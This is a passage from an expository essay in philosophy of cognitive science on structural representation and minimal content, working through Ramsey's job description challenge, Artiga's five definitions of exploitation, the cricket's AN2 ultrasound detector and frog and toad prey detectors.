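# Structural representation and minimal content in simple perceptual systems and artificial neural networks

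## What it means for an inner state to represent something

In cognitive science, a representation is a state inside an animal, a person or a machine that is about something, usually something outside, and that can be right or wrong about it. Much of the science of the mind relies on this idea. When a rat finds its way back to food, or a pedestrian sees a taxi coming and steps back, the usual explanation is that some inner state stood for the food's location or the taxi, and that the brain computed with it. There is far less agreement about what makes an inner state stand for anything. One popular answer, modelled on maps, is that a set of inner states represents part of the world when relations among the states mirror relations among things in that part of the world, and the system succeeds at what it does because of this mirroring. Philosophers call such a set of states a structural representation.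 They have applied the idea to cricket hearing, rat brains and, more recently, artificial neural networks, including language models whose inputs, outputs and training data consist almost entirely of text.

Philosophers have long puzzled over how a state inside the head can be about something outside it, such as a taxi in the street. Aristotle compared perception to wax taking the imprint of a signet ring, and in 1874 Franz Brentano made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental, as Martínez (2025) recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*. Psychologists and neuroscientists have explained behaviour in terms of representations for decades, but Shea (2018) admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the puzzle still has no agreed answer.

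### A thermometer and a map

In a thermometer on a kitchen wall, the height of the column is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The temperature of the kitchen is the target, the thing the vehicle is about. When the column stands at the 20-degree mark, the content is that the kitchen is at 20 degrees, and the reading is accurate if the kitchen is at 20 degrees. If afternoon sun falls on the bulb and the column climbs to 27 while the kitchen stays at 20, the reading is wrong.

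A paper map of Europe also has a vehicle (the printed sheet), a target (the continent) and content, which includes where Berlin lies in relation to Paris. A map that put Berlin west of Paris would be inaccurate. Here, though, the distances and directions between the dots matter as well as the dots, and the map works just as well in a drawer in Australia, with no causal contact with Europe. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, adds that people can discover a map's errors by using it, because if it keeps leading them astray, they conclude that it is wrong and find another way to navigate.

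Simple theories of representation fail to explain how a state can be in error. Suppose that a state represented whatever caused it. Sun on a thermometer's bulb can cause a reading of 27, and so can a hot kitchen. The reading would then mean "either the kitchen is at 27 degrees, or it is cooler and the sun is on the bulb", and it would be true in both cases. Nobody has ever held so crude a theory, as Martínez notes, but less crude ones have the same problem. The usual solution is to appeal to function. A heart both pumps and thumps, but its function is to pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics, the most active family of theories in the area, applies the same idea to representations. On this view, a state's content is determined by what the state, or the system using it, was selected by evolution or shaped by training to do.

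### Ramsey's demand

People read thermometers and maps. A forester can also work out a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, so, Martínez remarks, they represent nothing to anything in the tree. Brains and neural networks have no one inside to read their states, so for a state to represent something, another part of the system has to use it. A theory of representation has to explain what that use is.

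The philosopher William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, made this obligation explicit as the "job description challenge". Anyone who calls a physical state a representation must explain how it functions as one inside the system, beyond being one more cause in a chain. Giving the state a content is not enough, because the content also has to bear on what the state does. Ramsey became interested in the question in the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego and researchers there were developing connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. When he asked how exactly the nodes and connections were supposed to function as representations, he often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

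Ramsey's chief target is the detector, which he calls a "receptor". This is a state that one kind of stimulus reliably triggers and that in turn has a fixed effect. Neuroscientists routinely describe such a state as representing its usual trigger, but Ramsey thinks "relay circuits" or "causal mediators" would be better names. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, restates the argument using the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections though nobody supposes that its job is to represent them. Ward adds that an account of representation would also be inadequate if it were so strict that it excluded states that scientists usefully treat as representations.

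Ramsey thinks a great deal depends on this demand. In his view, classical computational theories, in which symbols serve as parts of an inner model of some domain, mostly meet it, but neuroscientific and connectionist theories mostly do not.

Philosophers disagree about whether detectors represent. On the liberal view they do, so even the firing of a photoreceptor has content. On the restrictive view, representation requires more than detection. Defenders of the restrictive view worry that if every reliable trigger produces a representation, the claim that the mind works by representing amounts to little more than the claim that the mind contains states that things set off, which is hard to deny and not very interesting. Liberals reply that there is no good reason to require more. The philosopher Robert Rupert, for example, holds that a scientific concept of representation need not match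 the everyday one, and that detectors count as representations when they are parts of a cognitive system. Ward reports this view without taking sides.

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin argue that naturalistic theories of representation fail because they cannot solve a "hard problem of content". As Rupert (2018) summarises their case, the structures these theories describe may affect behaviour, but never *as representations*. Such sceptics also offer rival explanations of behaviour. A fielder running for a high ball might compute where it will land, or she might simply run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which gets her to the right spot without any inner state that stands for the landing place.

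Structural representation seemed to offer an answer to both the deniers and the liberals. As Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations*, a map is clearly a representation and is very unlike a tripwire. If some inner states work the way maps do, then the deniers are wrong about those states, and the restrictive camp has a principled place to draw its line. This answer depends on what it means for an inner state to work the way a map does.

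### When two structures match

Start with the mirroring. Shea and Artiga both define structural correspondence as a mapping that preserves relations. Take some vehicles *v*₁, *v*₂, … with a relation *V* among them, and some things in the world *x*₁, *x*₂, … with a relation *H* among them. There is a structural correspondence between the two if and only if there is a function *f* that maps the vehicles onto the things such that, for every pair of vehicles,

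*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)).

In words: *V* holds between two vehicles exactly when *H* holds between the things they map to. ("Onto" means that every thing gets at least one vehicle. Two vehicles may share a thing.)

Suppose an animal has a nest at one end of a straight path, three feeding places along the path, and one inner unit for each feeding place.

| Unit | Firing rate (spikes per second) | Place it maps to | Distance from nest |
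|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | A | 2 m |
| u₂ | 20 | B | 5 m |
| u₃ | 40 | C | 9 m |

Let *V* be "fires more slowly than" and let *H* be "is nearer the nest than". There are nine ordered pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. *V* holds for only three of them: (u₁, u₂), (u₁, u₃) and (u₂, u₃). *H* holds only for the images of those three, (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C), so the correspondence is perfect. Now suppose u₂ drifts up to 50 spikes per second. u₃ then fires more slowly than u₂, but B is still nearer the nest than C, so the correspondence fails for two of the nine pairs, (u₂, u₃) and (u₃, u₂).

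For firing rates to represent distances, the relations among the rates must hold in the same pattern as the relations among the distances, even though a firing rate is nothing like a distance. Facchin's example is a sea chart on which darker blue corresponds to deeper water.

This correspondence preserves only order. From one unit to the next, the rates rise by 10 and then by 20, while the distances grow by 3 metres and then by 4, so the second gap is double the first for the rates but not for the distances. Anyone who wanted the units to mirror spacing as well would have to specify a different relation and check the correspondence again.

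### Why a match is cheap

The definition did not require *V* to be "fires more slowly than". If we scramble the mapping so that u₁ goes to C, u₂ to A and u₃ to B, that relation no longer fits, because u₁ fires more slowly than u₂ while C is farther from the nest than A. But we can define *W* as the relation that holds only from u₂ to u₃, from u₂ to u₁ and from u₃ to u₁. *W* agrees with "is nearer the nest than" on all nine pairs.

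Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so *W* qualifies, even though this looks like cheating. The same construction works in general. There are 2⁹ = 512 two-place relations on three things. For any of these relations on the places, and any one-to-one mapping from the units to the places, exactly one relation on the units will match. The only requirement is that there are as many units as places.

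Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman granted that the notion of structure is clear. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. But any collection with the right number of members has any given structure under *some* relation. So a person who knows only that some relation gives the world a certain structure knows at most how many things are in the world. For Newman, a statement about structure is informative only when it concerns a specified relation.

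Shea illustrates the point with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which corresponded structurally to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India long before the British surveyed the country. Shea counts the philosopher Nelson Goodman among the theorists who concluded that correspondence alone cannot be the basis of content.

Banning relations like *W* and admitting only natural ones, such as firing rate and distance, would not determine what the three units represent. "Fires more slowly than" puts them in an order, so it corresponds to every ranking of three things without ties, such as three macaques by dominance or three towns by population. Shea also thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides is too demanding, and that someone would still have to explain why some relations count and others don't.

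### Exploitation

Shea's answer is that the system and its tasks determine which relations matter. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among its inner states, and the external things and the relation among them must be significant for the system's tasks. When a correspondence between two such relations explains how the system performs a task, the system exploits that correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two questions that an experimenter could investigate separately.

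Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the relation between vehicles, not only to each vehicle individually. Williams borrows an example from Shea's earlier work in which neurons differ slightly in hue. Somebody could map the neurons in your brain onto things around you so that "redder than" among the neurons matched some relation among those things. The hues would still represent nothing, largely because no process in the brain responds to the colour difference between two neurons.

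Real signals can fail in the same way. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards than snakes, so some relation among the three calls corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the leopard call. Shea concludes that the monkeys exploit the correlation between each call and its predator but not the correspondence. He also requires the relation between vehicles to exist independently of how the rest of the system reacts to them. Otherwise "prompts a higher-aimed response than" would qualify as a relation among the calls, and arbitrary relations would again be allowed.

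Success relevance is about the other end of the mapping. Even if a brain does compute with some relation among its states, that relation corresponds to any number of things in the universe. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen, by sheer chance, to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's processing may be sensitive to the inner distances, and still the asteroids explain nothing about how the frog gets through its day. What is needed is that the system does its task better or worse depending on how closely the inner structure matches the outer one. (Which outcomes count as success is a further issue. Shea looks to history: the outcomes that natural selection, survival or learning from feedback reinforced.)

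This suggests testing a system by varying how closely the inner relation matches the outer one while holding everything else fixed. If performance rises and falls with the match, that is evidence that the system uses the relations. Artiga states this test explicitly, and finds it already in Shea and in the work of Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski.

The condition "hold the rest fixed" matters a great deal, as the imaginary animal shows. Suppose there is food at both B and C, so u₂ and u₃ are both active, and a comparing circuit sends the animal to whichever place has the slower-firing unit. Normally it walks 5 metres to B. If we then raise u₂ from 20 to 50 spikes per second, while keeping it active when and only when there is food at B, the animal walks 9 metres to C instead. Weakening the match made it forage worse, so this animal was exploiting the correspondence.

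Now consider a second animal that has the same units but no comparing circuit. Instead, each unit has its own fixed link to a motor routine, so the animal walks 5 metres when u₂ is active at all and 9 metres when u₃ is active. If we put food at one place at a time and push u₂ to 50 again, this animal also walks to B. Its units have the same firing rates and the same structural correspondence to the feeding places as the first animal's, but it doesn't use that correspondence.

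Artiga argues along these lines about photoreceptors, which fire at different rates in different light. A list of firing rates, each paired with its light intensity and downstream effect, explains everything the cell contributes without including any relations between the rates. The argument extends to the best-known map-like layout in the brain, in the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One hypothesis is that this layout merely saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, the animal would see just as well if the cells were rearranged with all their connections intact. According to Shea, it is still disputed whether anything downstream depends on the layout.

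Shea describes his own version of the test as rough-and-ready, and allows that in some cases it will be empty or give no clear answer. It is also hard, in a real brain or network, to change a relation between two states without also changing the states. A drop in performance could then come from damage to the individual states rather than from the changed relation, and a convincing experiment has to rule that out.

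### Five definitions

Critics of structural representation say that it includes simple detectors, which defenders say it obviously excludes. Artiga thinks they disagree because they mean different things by "exploiting" a structural correspondence. He distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the one before. All of them require the correspondence to help explain how the system performs some task.

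- DEF1: the system uses the vehicles, and the correspondence explains how each vehicle comes to occur in the right circumstances.
- DEF2: the system uses the relations among the vehicles as well as the vehicles.
- DEF3: in addition, some component of the system is causally sensitive to the relation between vehicles.
- DEF4: in addition, the use is rich, meaning that the system performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles, such as addition and multiplication.
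- DEF5: in addition, the system uses the structure offline, when current input does not drive it.

(Facchin, who distinguishes four types of structural representation, reads Artiga's five definitions as progressive refinements of just one of them. So the list is a scale of strictness and probably not a complete inventory.)

Artiga thinks DEF1 is weak enough that on–off detectors typically meet it. His example for DEF2 is a bee that has learned to associate a colour with nectar. The strength of the connection between the two inner states is supposed to correspond to a real link between that colour and nectar. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink. The bees nearby learn to go for pink, while bees beside a sunflower field learn to go for yellow. Once the paint has gone, the garden bees still have a strong connection that matches no lasting link in the world, and they forage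 worse. Association therefore meets DEF2, but it probably doesn't meet DEF3, because nothing else in the bee needs to register how strong the connection is.

DEF3 calls for such a further component, and Artiga illustrates it with a hypothesis about vision. When a person looks at a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape. The binding problem is how the brain keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. According to one proposal, if the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony, that marks the two properties as belonging to one object. The vehicles are the two cells' activity, *V* is synchrony, and *H* is the relation that two properties have when a single object has both. The sensitive component would be a coincidence detector, a neuron that responds when its inputs arrive together.

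Artiga cites a 1996 experiment in which Kreiter and Singer recorded from two cells in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual system, in an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed both their receptive fields, but not when two separate bars crossed the same fields. This is good evidence that *V* goes along with *H*, but weaker evidence of exploitation, because the experimenters observed the synchrony without altering it. Testing for exploitation would require disrupting the synchrony while each cell still responds to its own feature, and checking whether the animal starts to mix up which features belong together. Artiga describes the role of these rhythms as speculative, so binding by synchrony is best taken as a clear example of what would satisfy DEF3 if the hypothesis is true.

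Synchrony would probably fail DEF4 anyway, since it marks only that two features belong to the same object. An insect makes richer use of an inner state when it returns to food by matching views. It stores a snapshot of the scene around the food, later compares the snapshot with what it currently sees, and moves to reduce the difference. Researchers disagree about how bees compute that difference, but their models involve operations such as averaging and subtracting vectors. The standard example for DEF5 is the rat's hippocampus, where cells that stand for places fire in sequence before the rat sets out.

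### Minimal content

Martínez and Facchin distinguish the status question, whether a state represents at all, from the content question, what it represents. Facchin holds that the status question is logically prior, since a state has to be a representation before it can represent one thing rather than another, but he allows that quite different facts might settle the two. Separating the questions lets people who disagree about status still work on content. Even someone who firmly doubts that a detector represents anything can ask what its minimal content would be if it did.

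A state's minimal content is the least specific condition on the world that the state could still represent correctly or incorrectly. Asking for the minimum guards against overly specific descriptions. An experimenter who knows that an animal's feeding places lie at 5 and 9 metres will naturally describe the animal's inner states in metres, whether or not anything in the animal depends on metres.

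The content "B is nearer than C" is enough to explain why the animal with the comparing circuit succeeds when choosing between B and C. The more specific content "B is 5 metres from the nest and C is 9" is not needed, because the circuit responds only to which unit fires more slowly. If the units' rates were changed from 10, 20 and 40 to 10, 11 and 12, the animal would make all the same choices. "B is nearer than C" also leaves room for error, as when the animal with the altered u₂ walked 9 metres to C. "One of the two places is nearer" would be too weak. It would be true whichever unit fired more slowly, so the animal could never be wrong about it, and it would not explain why the animal heads for B.

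The minimal content can also be richer than it first seemed. Suppose the animal eats before each trip, and eats more when the unit for its destination fires faster. If the firing rates were moved closer together, it would then eat too little before going to C, so its states would have to represent how far away the places are. An experimenter could test for this by changing the spacing of the rates but not their order.

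## Whether a cricket's ultrasound detector represents anything

The cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* flies at night, when bats hunt. Bats find insects by emitting ultrasound and listening for the echoes, so a cricket that can hear ultrasound gets some warning. Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* describes how the cricket detects it. The cricket's eardrums are on its front legs, and sound that moves them excites 60 to 70 receptor cells. About a quarter of these cells respond best to high frequencies, including ultrasound. The rest respond to low frequencies and are probably used for communication with other crickets. The high-frequency cells excite a neuron called AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away.

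AN2 is a clear example of a detector, since one kind of stimulus sets it off and it has one characteristic effect. Structural representations are supposed to be like maps and unlike tripwires. Several philosophers have argued that AN2 doesn't fall on the tripwire side, even though one would expect it to.

### A correspondence with two states

To show what these critics have in mind, Artiga reduces the cricket's ear to a single cell that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is only background noise. Suppose that the cell's firing rate is 50 times higher when on than when off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. Let *V* be "has 50 times the firing rate of" and let *H* be "has 20,000 times the frequency of". Map "on" to ultrasound and "off" to background noise. Of the four ordered pairs of cell states, counting each state paired with itself,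 *V* holds only for (on, off). *H* holds only for the matching pair, (ultrasound, background noise), so the two structures correspond perfectly.

The figures are only illustrative, and any other ratios would have worked as well. Ultrasound begins at about 20,000 hertz, so a sound with a frequency 20,000 times lower would be at about one hertz, which is not typical of the sounds in a field at night.

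The correspondence also helps the cricket. If the cell were on in background noise and off in ultrasound, the cricket would flee without cause and ignore bats. So the correspondence helps explain how each state occurs at the right moment, and the cricket uses those states to escape. This is enough to satisfy DEF1, the weakest of the five definitions.

### The case for treating detectors as structural representations

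Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that Ramsey's contrast between detectors and structural representations disappears once both notions are made precise. Morgan takes an account of structural representation from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. An inner system represents an outer one if the two correspond in structure, if causal influence from the outer system maintains the correspondence, and if the inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one. The account of detectors comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state represents a condition if it responds reliably to that condition and if evolution or learning has given it a role in behaviour because of that response.

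Gallistel's account seems to also require a correspondence in structure. But Morgan points out that anything that varies reliably with a condition already has one, and concludes that receptors "just are structural representations." Fruit flies, for example, have heat-sensitive neurons whose activity varies in proportion to the temperature, so relations among the activity levels match relations among temperatures. A cell with only two states does this more coarsely, just as a dashboard's oil light is coarser than its fuel gauge.

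A defender of the distinction might say that real inner models work offline and detectors don't. Morgan replies with an example from plants. Nearly all organisms have circadian clocks, which are biochemical oscillators with a period of roughly 24 hours that daylight synchronizes with the sun. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and its clock lets it do this for several days without sunlight. The clock corresponds to the cycle of day and night, guides the plant's behavior, and runs without current input, so Morgan is willing to call it a representation. But a mallow has no memories and makes no plans, so structural representation, even with offline use added, cannot be what makes a representation *mental*. Morgan thinks explaining that will require a different account, which has yet to be written.

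Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, also group detectors with structural representations. Their example is a spring that lengthens by a centimetre for each full gram hung on it and doesn't move in between. Its length still corresponds to weight, only less finely than an ordinary spring's. If the step is increased to 2 grams, then 4, then 8, and so on until the spring has a single step at 100 kilograms, the spring becomes a switch. The correspondence never vanished along the way, so the switch must still have it. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that detectors are the limiting case of structural representations, so if one kind has trouble explaining how content affects behaviour, or why a state has one content rather than another, the other does too. They say they are not defending detectors as such.

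Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, accepts much of this reasoning but reaches a far more negative conclusion. He begins with Paweł Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, the strictest he can find. It requires that the vehicle be structurally similar to its target, that the system exploit this similarity to guide its actions, that the vehicle be able to operate out of causal contact with the target, and that the system be able to detect the vehicle's errors.

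Facchin then describes a smoke alarm with a sensor on the ceiling. When smoke reaches the sensor, a switch closes and the alarm sounds. Some fires produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire has gone out and never reach the sensor. So the owner adds a capacitor between the switch and the alarm, which charges while the fire burns and discharges slowly afterward. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes linger, although the capacitor has no contact with them. Finally, the owner adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms a fire, which lets the device correct its own false alarms.

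Facchin thinks the capacitor now meets all four conditions, even though it is just a battery that keeps a bell ringing. He argues that the detectors in a real robot, which learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, meet them too. Morgan treats such detectors as representations, but Facchin, like Ramsey, takes them to be mere links in a causal chain. He concludes that if some of them satisfy the strictest definition of structural representation, then satisfying it is not enough to make a state a representation, even if the state is map-like.

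### Doubling the ratio

All of these arguments depend on a detector *using* its correspondence, and Artiga thinks it does so only in the thin sense of DEF1. He imagines injecting crickets with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on than when off, instead of 50 times. The cell still turns on in ultrasound and off in its absence as reliably as before. The correspondence is gone, because *V*, "has 50 times the firing rate of", no longer holds between the two states, while *H* still holds between the two sounds. But the crickets should escape from bats as well as before. Their escape therefore didn't depend on the relation between the states, so the cell meets DEF1 but fails DEF2.

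A critic could object that Artiga has broken the wrong relation, since the injection preserves "fires faster than", which corresponds to "is higher in frequency than". To break that correspondence, we would have to make the cell fire slowly in ultrasound and fast in background noise. If the steering circuit still responds to fast firing, the cricket then flees from background noise and ignores bats, but that is because each state now has the wrong effect. If we also rewire the circuit to respond to slow firing, the cricket escapes bats as before, even though the order of the rates is reversed. So the order doesn't matter either, as long as each state has its own stimulus and its own effect. Besides, one cell is never on and off at the same time, so the circuit can't compare the two states unless it keeps some record of the cell's earlier activity.

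Facchin's cleverer candidate for a relation that matters is order in time. If ultrasound comes, goes and comes again, the cell has to switch on, off and on again at matching intervals, or the cricket is in danger. Every detector needs this correspondence, so it can hardly be irrelevant to how the detector works.

Nobody can run Artiga's test on the cricket's detector. The test weakens the relation between states while keeping each state tied to its stimulus, but the order of the detector's states can only be wrong if some state occurs at the wrong time, and that mistake alone is enough to explain the dead cricket. To show that the order itself matters, an experimenter would need to find that the cricket's response to "on" depends on what the cell did before. Facchin would deny that anything more needs to be found, because he thinks that indicating something is a case of structural similarity.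 One can talk that way, but then "exploiting a structural correspondence" means little more than "having a detector that works" and no longer separates maps from tripwires. Facchin would probably be happy with that result, but a defender of structural representation has good reason to use the stricter sense, in which the relation between states must itself matter.

Real crickets may do more than the idealised one. AN2 produces both isolated spikes and rapid bursts, and in experiments that Artiga cites, the bursts rather than the isolated spikes reliably signalled where the sound came from and predicted the animal's response. There is an AN2 on each side of the body, and if the motor system compares the two to choose which way to turn, then a relation between the two cells' activity helps determine the turn, and the pair would be a candidate for DEF3. An experimenter could test this by raising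 the activity of one cell alone, and then of both by the same amount.

The photoreceptor is a harder case than the on–off cell because it has many firing rates, though Artiga thinks the relations among those rates go unused too. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, who defend the distinction between detectors and structural representations in *Structural representations* (2017), make a similar point with a thermostat. Its metal strip takes a different shape at each temperature, but the shapes are jumbled, so the one for 33 degrees is more like the one for 17 than the one for 34. The thermostat still keeps the room comfortable as long as each shape switches the furnace correctly.

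Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the order is still there for anyone who knows how the system uses the shapes. They imagine a four-by-four sheet of brain cells with the middle four active, forming a square. If we rearrange the cells into a single row, we can no longer see the square, but later processing that treats each cell as before will still recover it.

Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about the sheet, and Artiga would agree. If the layout of the primary visual cortex only saves energy, he counts it as idle too. But the sheet differs from the thermostat because the processing that recovers the square has to combine cells according to which counts as above or beside which, whereas each shape in the thermostat needs only its own link to the furnace. Nirshberg and Shapiro concede Shea's point that the vervets' three alarm calls, taken together, are not a structural representation. They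 maintain that each call is a structural representation by itself, which brings back the problem of the idle ratio.

Still, order may matter in a real photoreceptor because cells are noisy. If similar rates go with similar intensities, a slightly wrong rate produces a slightly wrong response. If the code is jumbled, an equally small error at dusk could produce the response suited to noon. Suppose an experimenter could jumble the code, adjust the connections to match and leave the noise unchanged. If the animal then saw worse, the correspondence between the order of the rates and the order of the intensities would have been contributing to its success, and the photoreceptor would have a claim to meet DEF2. Artiga allows that some detectors might meet it. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley argues that an account of analog devices such as liquid thermometers can be extended to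 cover structural representation.

### The liberal case

The on–off cell might represent something without being a structural representation, and Artiga himself thinks it does. In his defence of liberal representationalism, he extends the claim to much simpler creatures. Some bacteria contain magnetic organelles that line up with the Earth's field and guide them down to water with little oxygen. A Venus flytrap closes when an insect touches the trigger hairs inside its leaves. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* finds people by following carbon dioxide, heat and compounds in sweat such as lactic acid.

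Many philosophers count it against a theory if it treats detectors like the cricket's as representations. Ruth Millikan's own theory does treat them that way, but she has called them representations only "in the way zero is a number". Artiga disagrees. He holds that many detectors are as genuinely representational as beliefs, and argues that they do what we expect representations to do.

We expect content to help explain behaviour. Artiga borrows Dretske's distinction between what triggers a response and what set up the connection behind it. A bat's cry triggers the cricket's turn. AN2's firing makes crickets turn because, among their ancestors, it was correlated with the presence of bats, and natural selection favoured the animals in which it caused a turn. On this account, content helps to explain why the connection between firing and turning exists.

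Dretske thought that only learned states could have content that explains behaviour. He observed that if the signal for "bat" came to indicate a willing mate instead, moths would keep fleeing from it, so what the signal indicates seems to make no difference to their behaviour. Artiga replies that a moth that had *learned* to flee would also keep fleeing until it had time to learn otherwise.

We also expect talk of content to be useful in research, and Artiga's best example of this is how ants treat their dead. Fire ants scatter corpses around the nest, leafcutters put them in refuse chambers, and other species bury or eat them. Different species also identify corpses by different chemicals. If we describe all these ants as detecting a dead nestmate, we can group mechanisms that share neither a stimulus nor a response.

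Finally, detectors can be wrong. In one species, living ants have the same corpse chemicals as dead ones, along with others that block the removal response. If a live ant stopped producing the blocking chemicals, its nestmates would carry it out as if it were dead.

Todd Ganson (2020), in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, defends a similar view by asking what happens when we change the information a sensory state carries but not its causal role. Pheromone-induced ovulation is a good test because it is so inflexible. In some mammals, a chemical from the male automatically triggers ovulation in the female. Suppose this chemical became present everywhere, even where there were no males. The female's sensory state would have the same immediate cause and the same effect as before, but she would now ovulate when there was no chance of mating. Only what the state indicated about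 males would have changed, so that information must have been contributing to her success.

### Whether content has any work to do

The restrictive reply is that we can fully explain the cricket's behaviour without mentioning content. The bat's cry moves the eardrum, the receptors fire, AN2 fires and the cricket turns. Each step causes the next, and "AN2 represents a bat" doesn't add a step. Artiga, who associates this objection with Peter Schulte, answers it with the example of clothes-moth traps. The traps give off female pheromone, and the males fly in and die. Artiga says that a female ready to mate explains the males' behaviour, even though no such female is there. A purely causal account has to leave her out, because she didn't cause anything.

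That overstates the case, because the pheromone is there and causes the flight. But the pheromone doesn't explain why moths have such a ruinous response to it. To explain that, we do need to mention females, because in the past the males that followed the scent found mates. A critic can say all this in terms of evolutionary function, without using the word "content". Artiga anticipates this objection. He replies that if teleosemantics is right, having the right function and history is the same as having content, so the critic has given the representational explanation in other words.

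This is a fair defence, but it relies on teleosemantics, and Artiga had hoped to make his case without any such theory. It is also open to Facchin's example of the firing pin in a gun. The pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, gunsmiths include the pin for that reason, and the worse the match between pin and trigger, the more the gun fires at random. So the pin has a function, correlates with the trigger and contributes to the gun's success, but few people would say it represents the trigger. Shea avoids some such cases by requiring robustness, meaning that the system produces its outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Artiga answers that robustness would make crickets better at escaping without making content any more relevant to how they escape.

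The restrictive reply shows that content is not an additional cause between the ear and the wings, but it doesn't show that the causal chain explains everything. From the eardrum onwards, the chain is the same whether a bat or a loudspeaker sets it off. Yet the turn saves the cricket's life if the sound comes from a bat and wastes its energy if it comes from a loudspeaker. To explain that difference, we have to mention the bat, but we can do so equally well by saying that AN2 "has the function of firing when a bat is near" or that it "represents a bat". It is hard to think of an experiment on crickets that would favour one wording over the other.

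Dan Hutto and Erik Myin would insist on the wording without "represents". They argue that covariation is not content, because content can be true or false and a correlation can only hold or fail to hold. AN2's firing correlates with the presence of bats, as the number of a tree's rings correlates with its age, but in their view this doesn't give the firing content. They accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses at particular things in the world, but deny that this directedness amounts to content.

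A representationalist can agree that correlation is not content. On Dretske's view and Artiga's, AN2's correlation with bats only explains why selection favoured the cell. The resulting function sets a standard for when the cell's firing is correct, which a correlation alone could not do. If every burst of ultrasound in a laboratory came from a loudspeaker, AN2's firing would correlate perfectly with the loudspeaker, but it would be wrong every time if the cell's function is to detect bats.

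Hutto and Myin can still say that something can fall short of a standard without being false. A heart that beats without pumping falls short, but it doesn't misdescribe anything. That heart is defective or damaged, though, whereas the ear, neurons and wings of a cricket that flees from a loudspeaker all work as they should. Its turn is wasted only because of conditions outside the cricket. A state that can work properly and still fail to fit the world has something very like a condition of accuracy.

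If the cricket's ultrasound-detecting cell represents anything, its content is about as simple as content can be, either "bat nearby" or perhaps only "ultrasound". If it is only "ultrasound", a loudspeaker playing ultrasound makes it true, and an experimenter would need to stimulate the cell with an electrode to make it false. The content doesn't include frequency ratios, because the cricket never used them. But a working smoke alarm also goes off for burnt toast, and anyone who won't say that the alarm represents fires has no reason to say that the cricket's cell represents bats.

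## What the frog's prey detector says about the world

Philosophers have argued for decades about choices like the one between "bat nearby" and "ultrasound". Their usual example is the frog, which snaps at passing flies and at many other things. They take for granted that the frog's detector represents something, but disagree about what it represents.

### What sets the detector off

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from single fibres in the optic nerve of the frog *Rana pipiens*. Frogs hunt by sight and take little notice of anything still. A frog will starve surrounded by motionless food, yet it leaps at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the retina with spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues wanted to use objects that a frog would chase or flee. They put an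 aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects around its inner surface.

Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. Some respond to sharp edges, moving or still, some only to moving edges, and some to dimming. The rest, which they named convexity detectors and were tempted to call "bug perceivers", respond to a small object that moves into view. The object must be darker than its background and no more than about 3 degrees wide. When they moved a large dark square through the region that one of these fibres covers, the fibre responded if a corner came first but not if a straight edge did. They waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph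 and moved the two together, the fibre didn't respond. Its responses changed little when they made the light 300 times dimmer.

These recordings show what excites the fibres, but not how the frog uses their signals. The frogs lay still on a cork platform under a damp cloth and could not snap at anything.

Jörg-Peter Ewert studied how toads' behaviour and nerve cells respond to the same stimuli. In his standard set-up, a toad sits in a glass cylinder while a small black bar circles it at a steady speed, and the experimenter counts how many times a minute the toad turns towards the bar. The toad turns often when the bar travels lengthwise, like a crawling worm, and up to a point it turns more often for a longer bar. If the same bar stands upright and travels crosswise, the toad mostly ignores it. Ewert also recorded from the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain where most of the optic nerve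 ends. Cells there, which he labelled T5.2, fired more for the lengthwise bar than for the crosswise one, roughly in line with how often the toad turned. Toads with damage to a neighbouring region, the pretectum, no longer distinguish between the two and go after crosswise bars and even large objects that they would normally avoid.

### Four descriptions of one state

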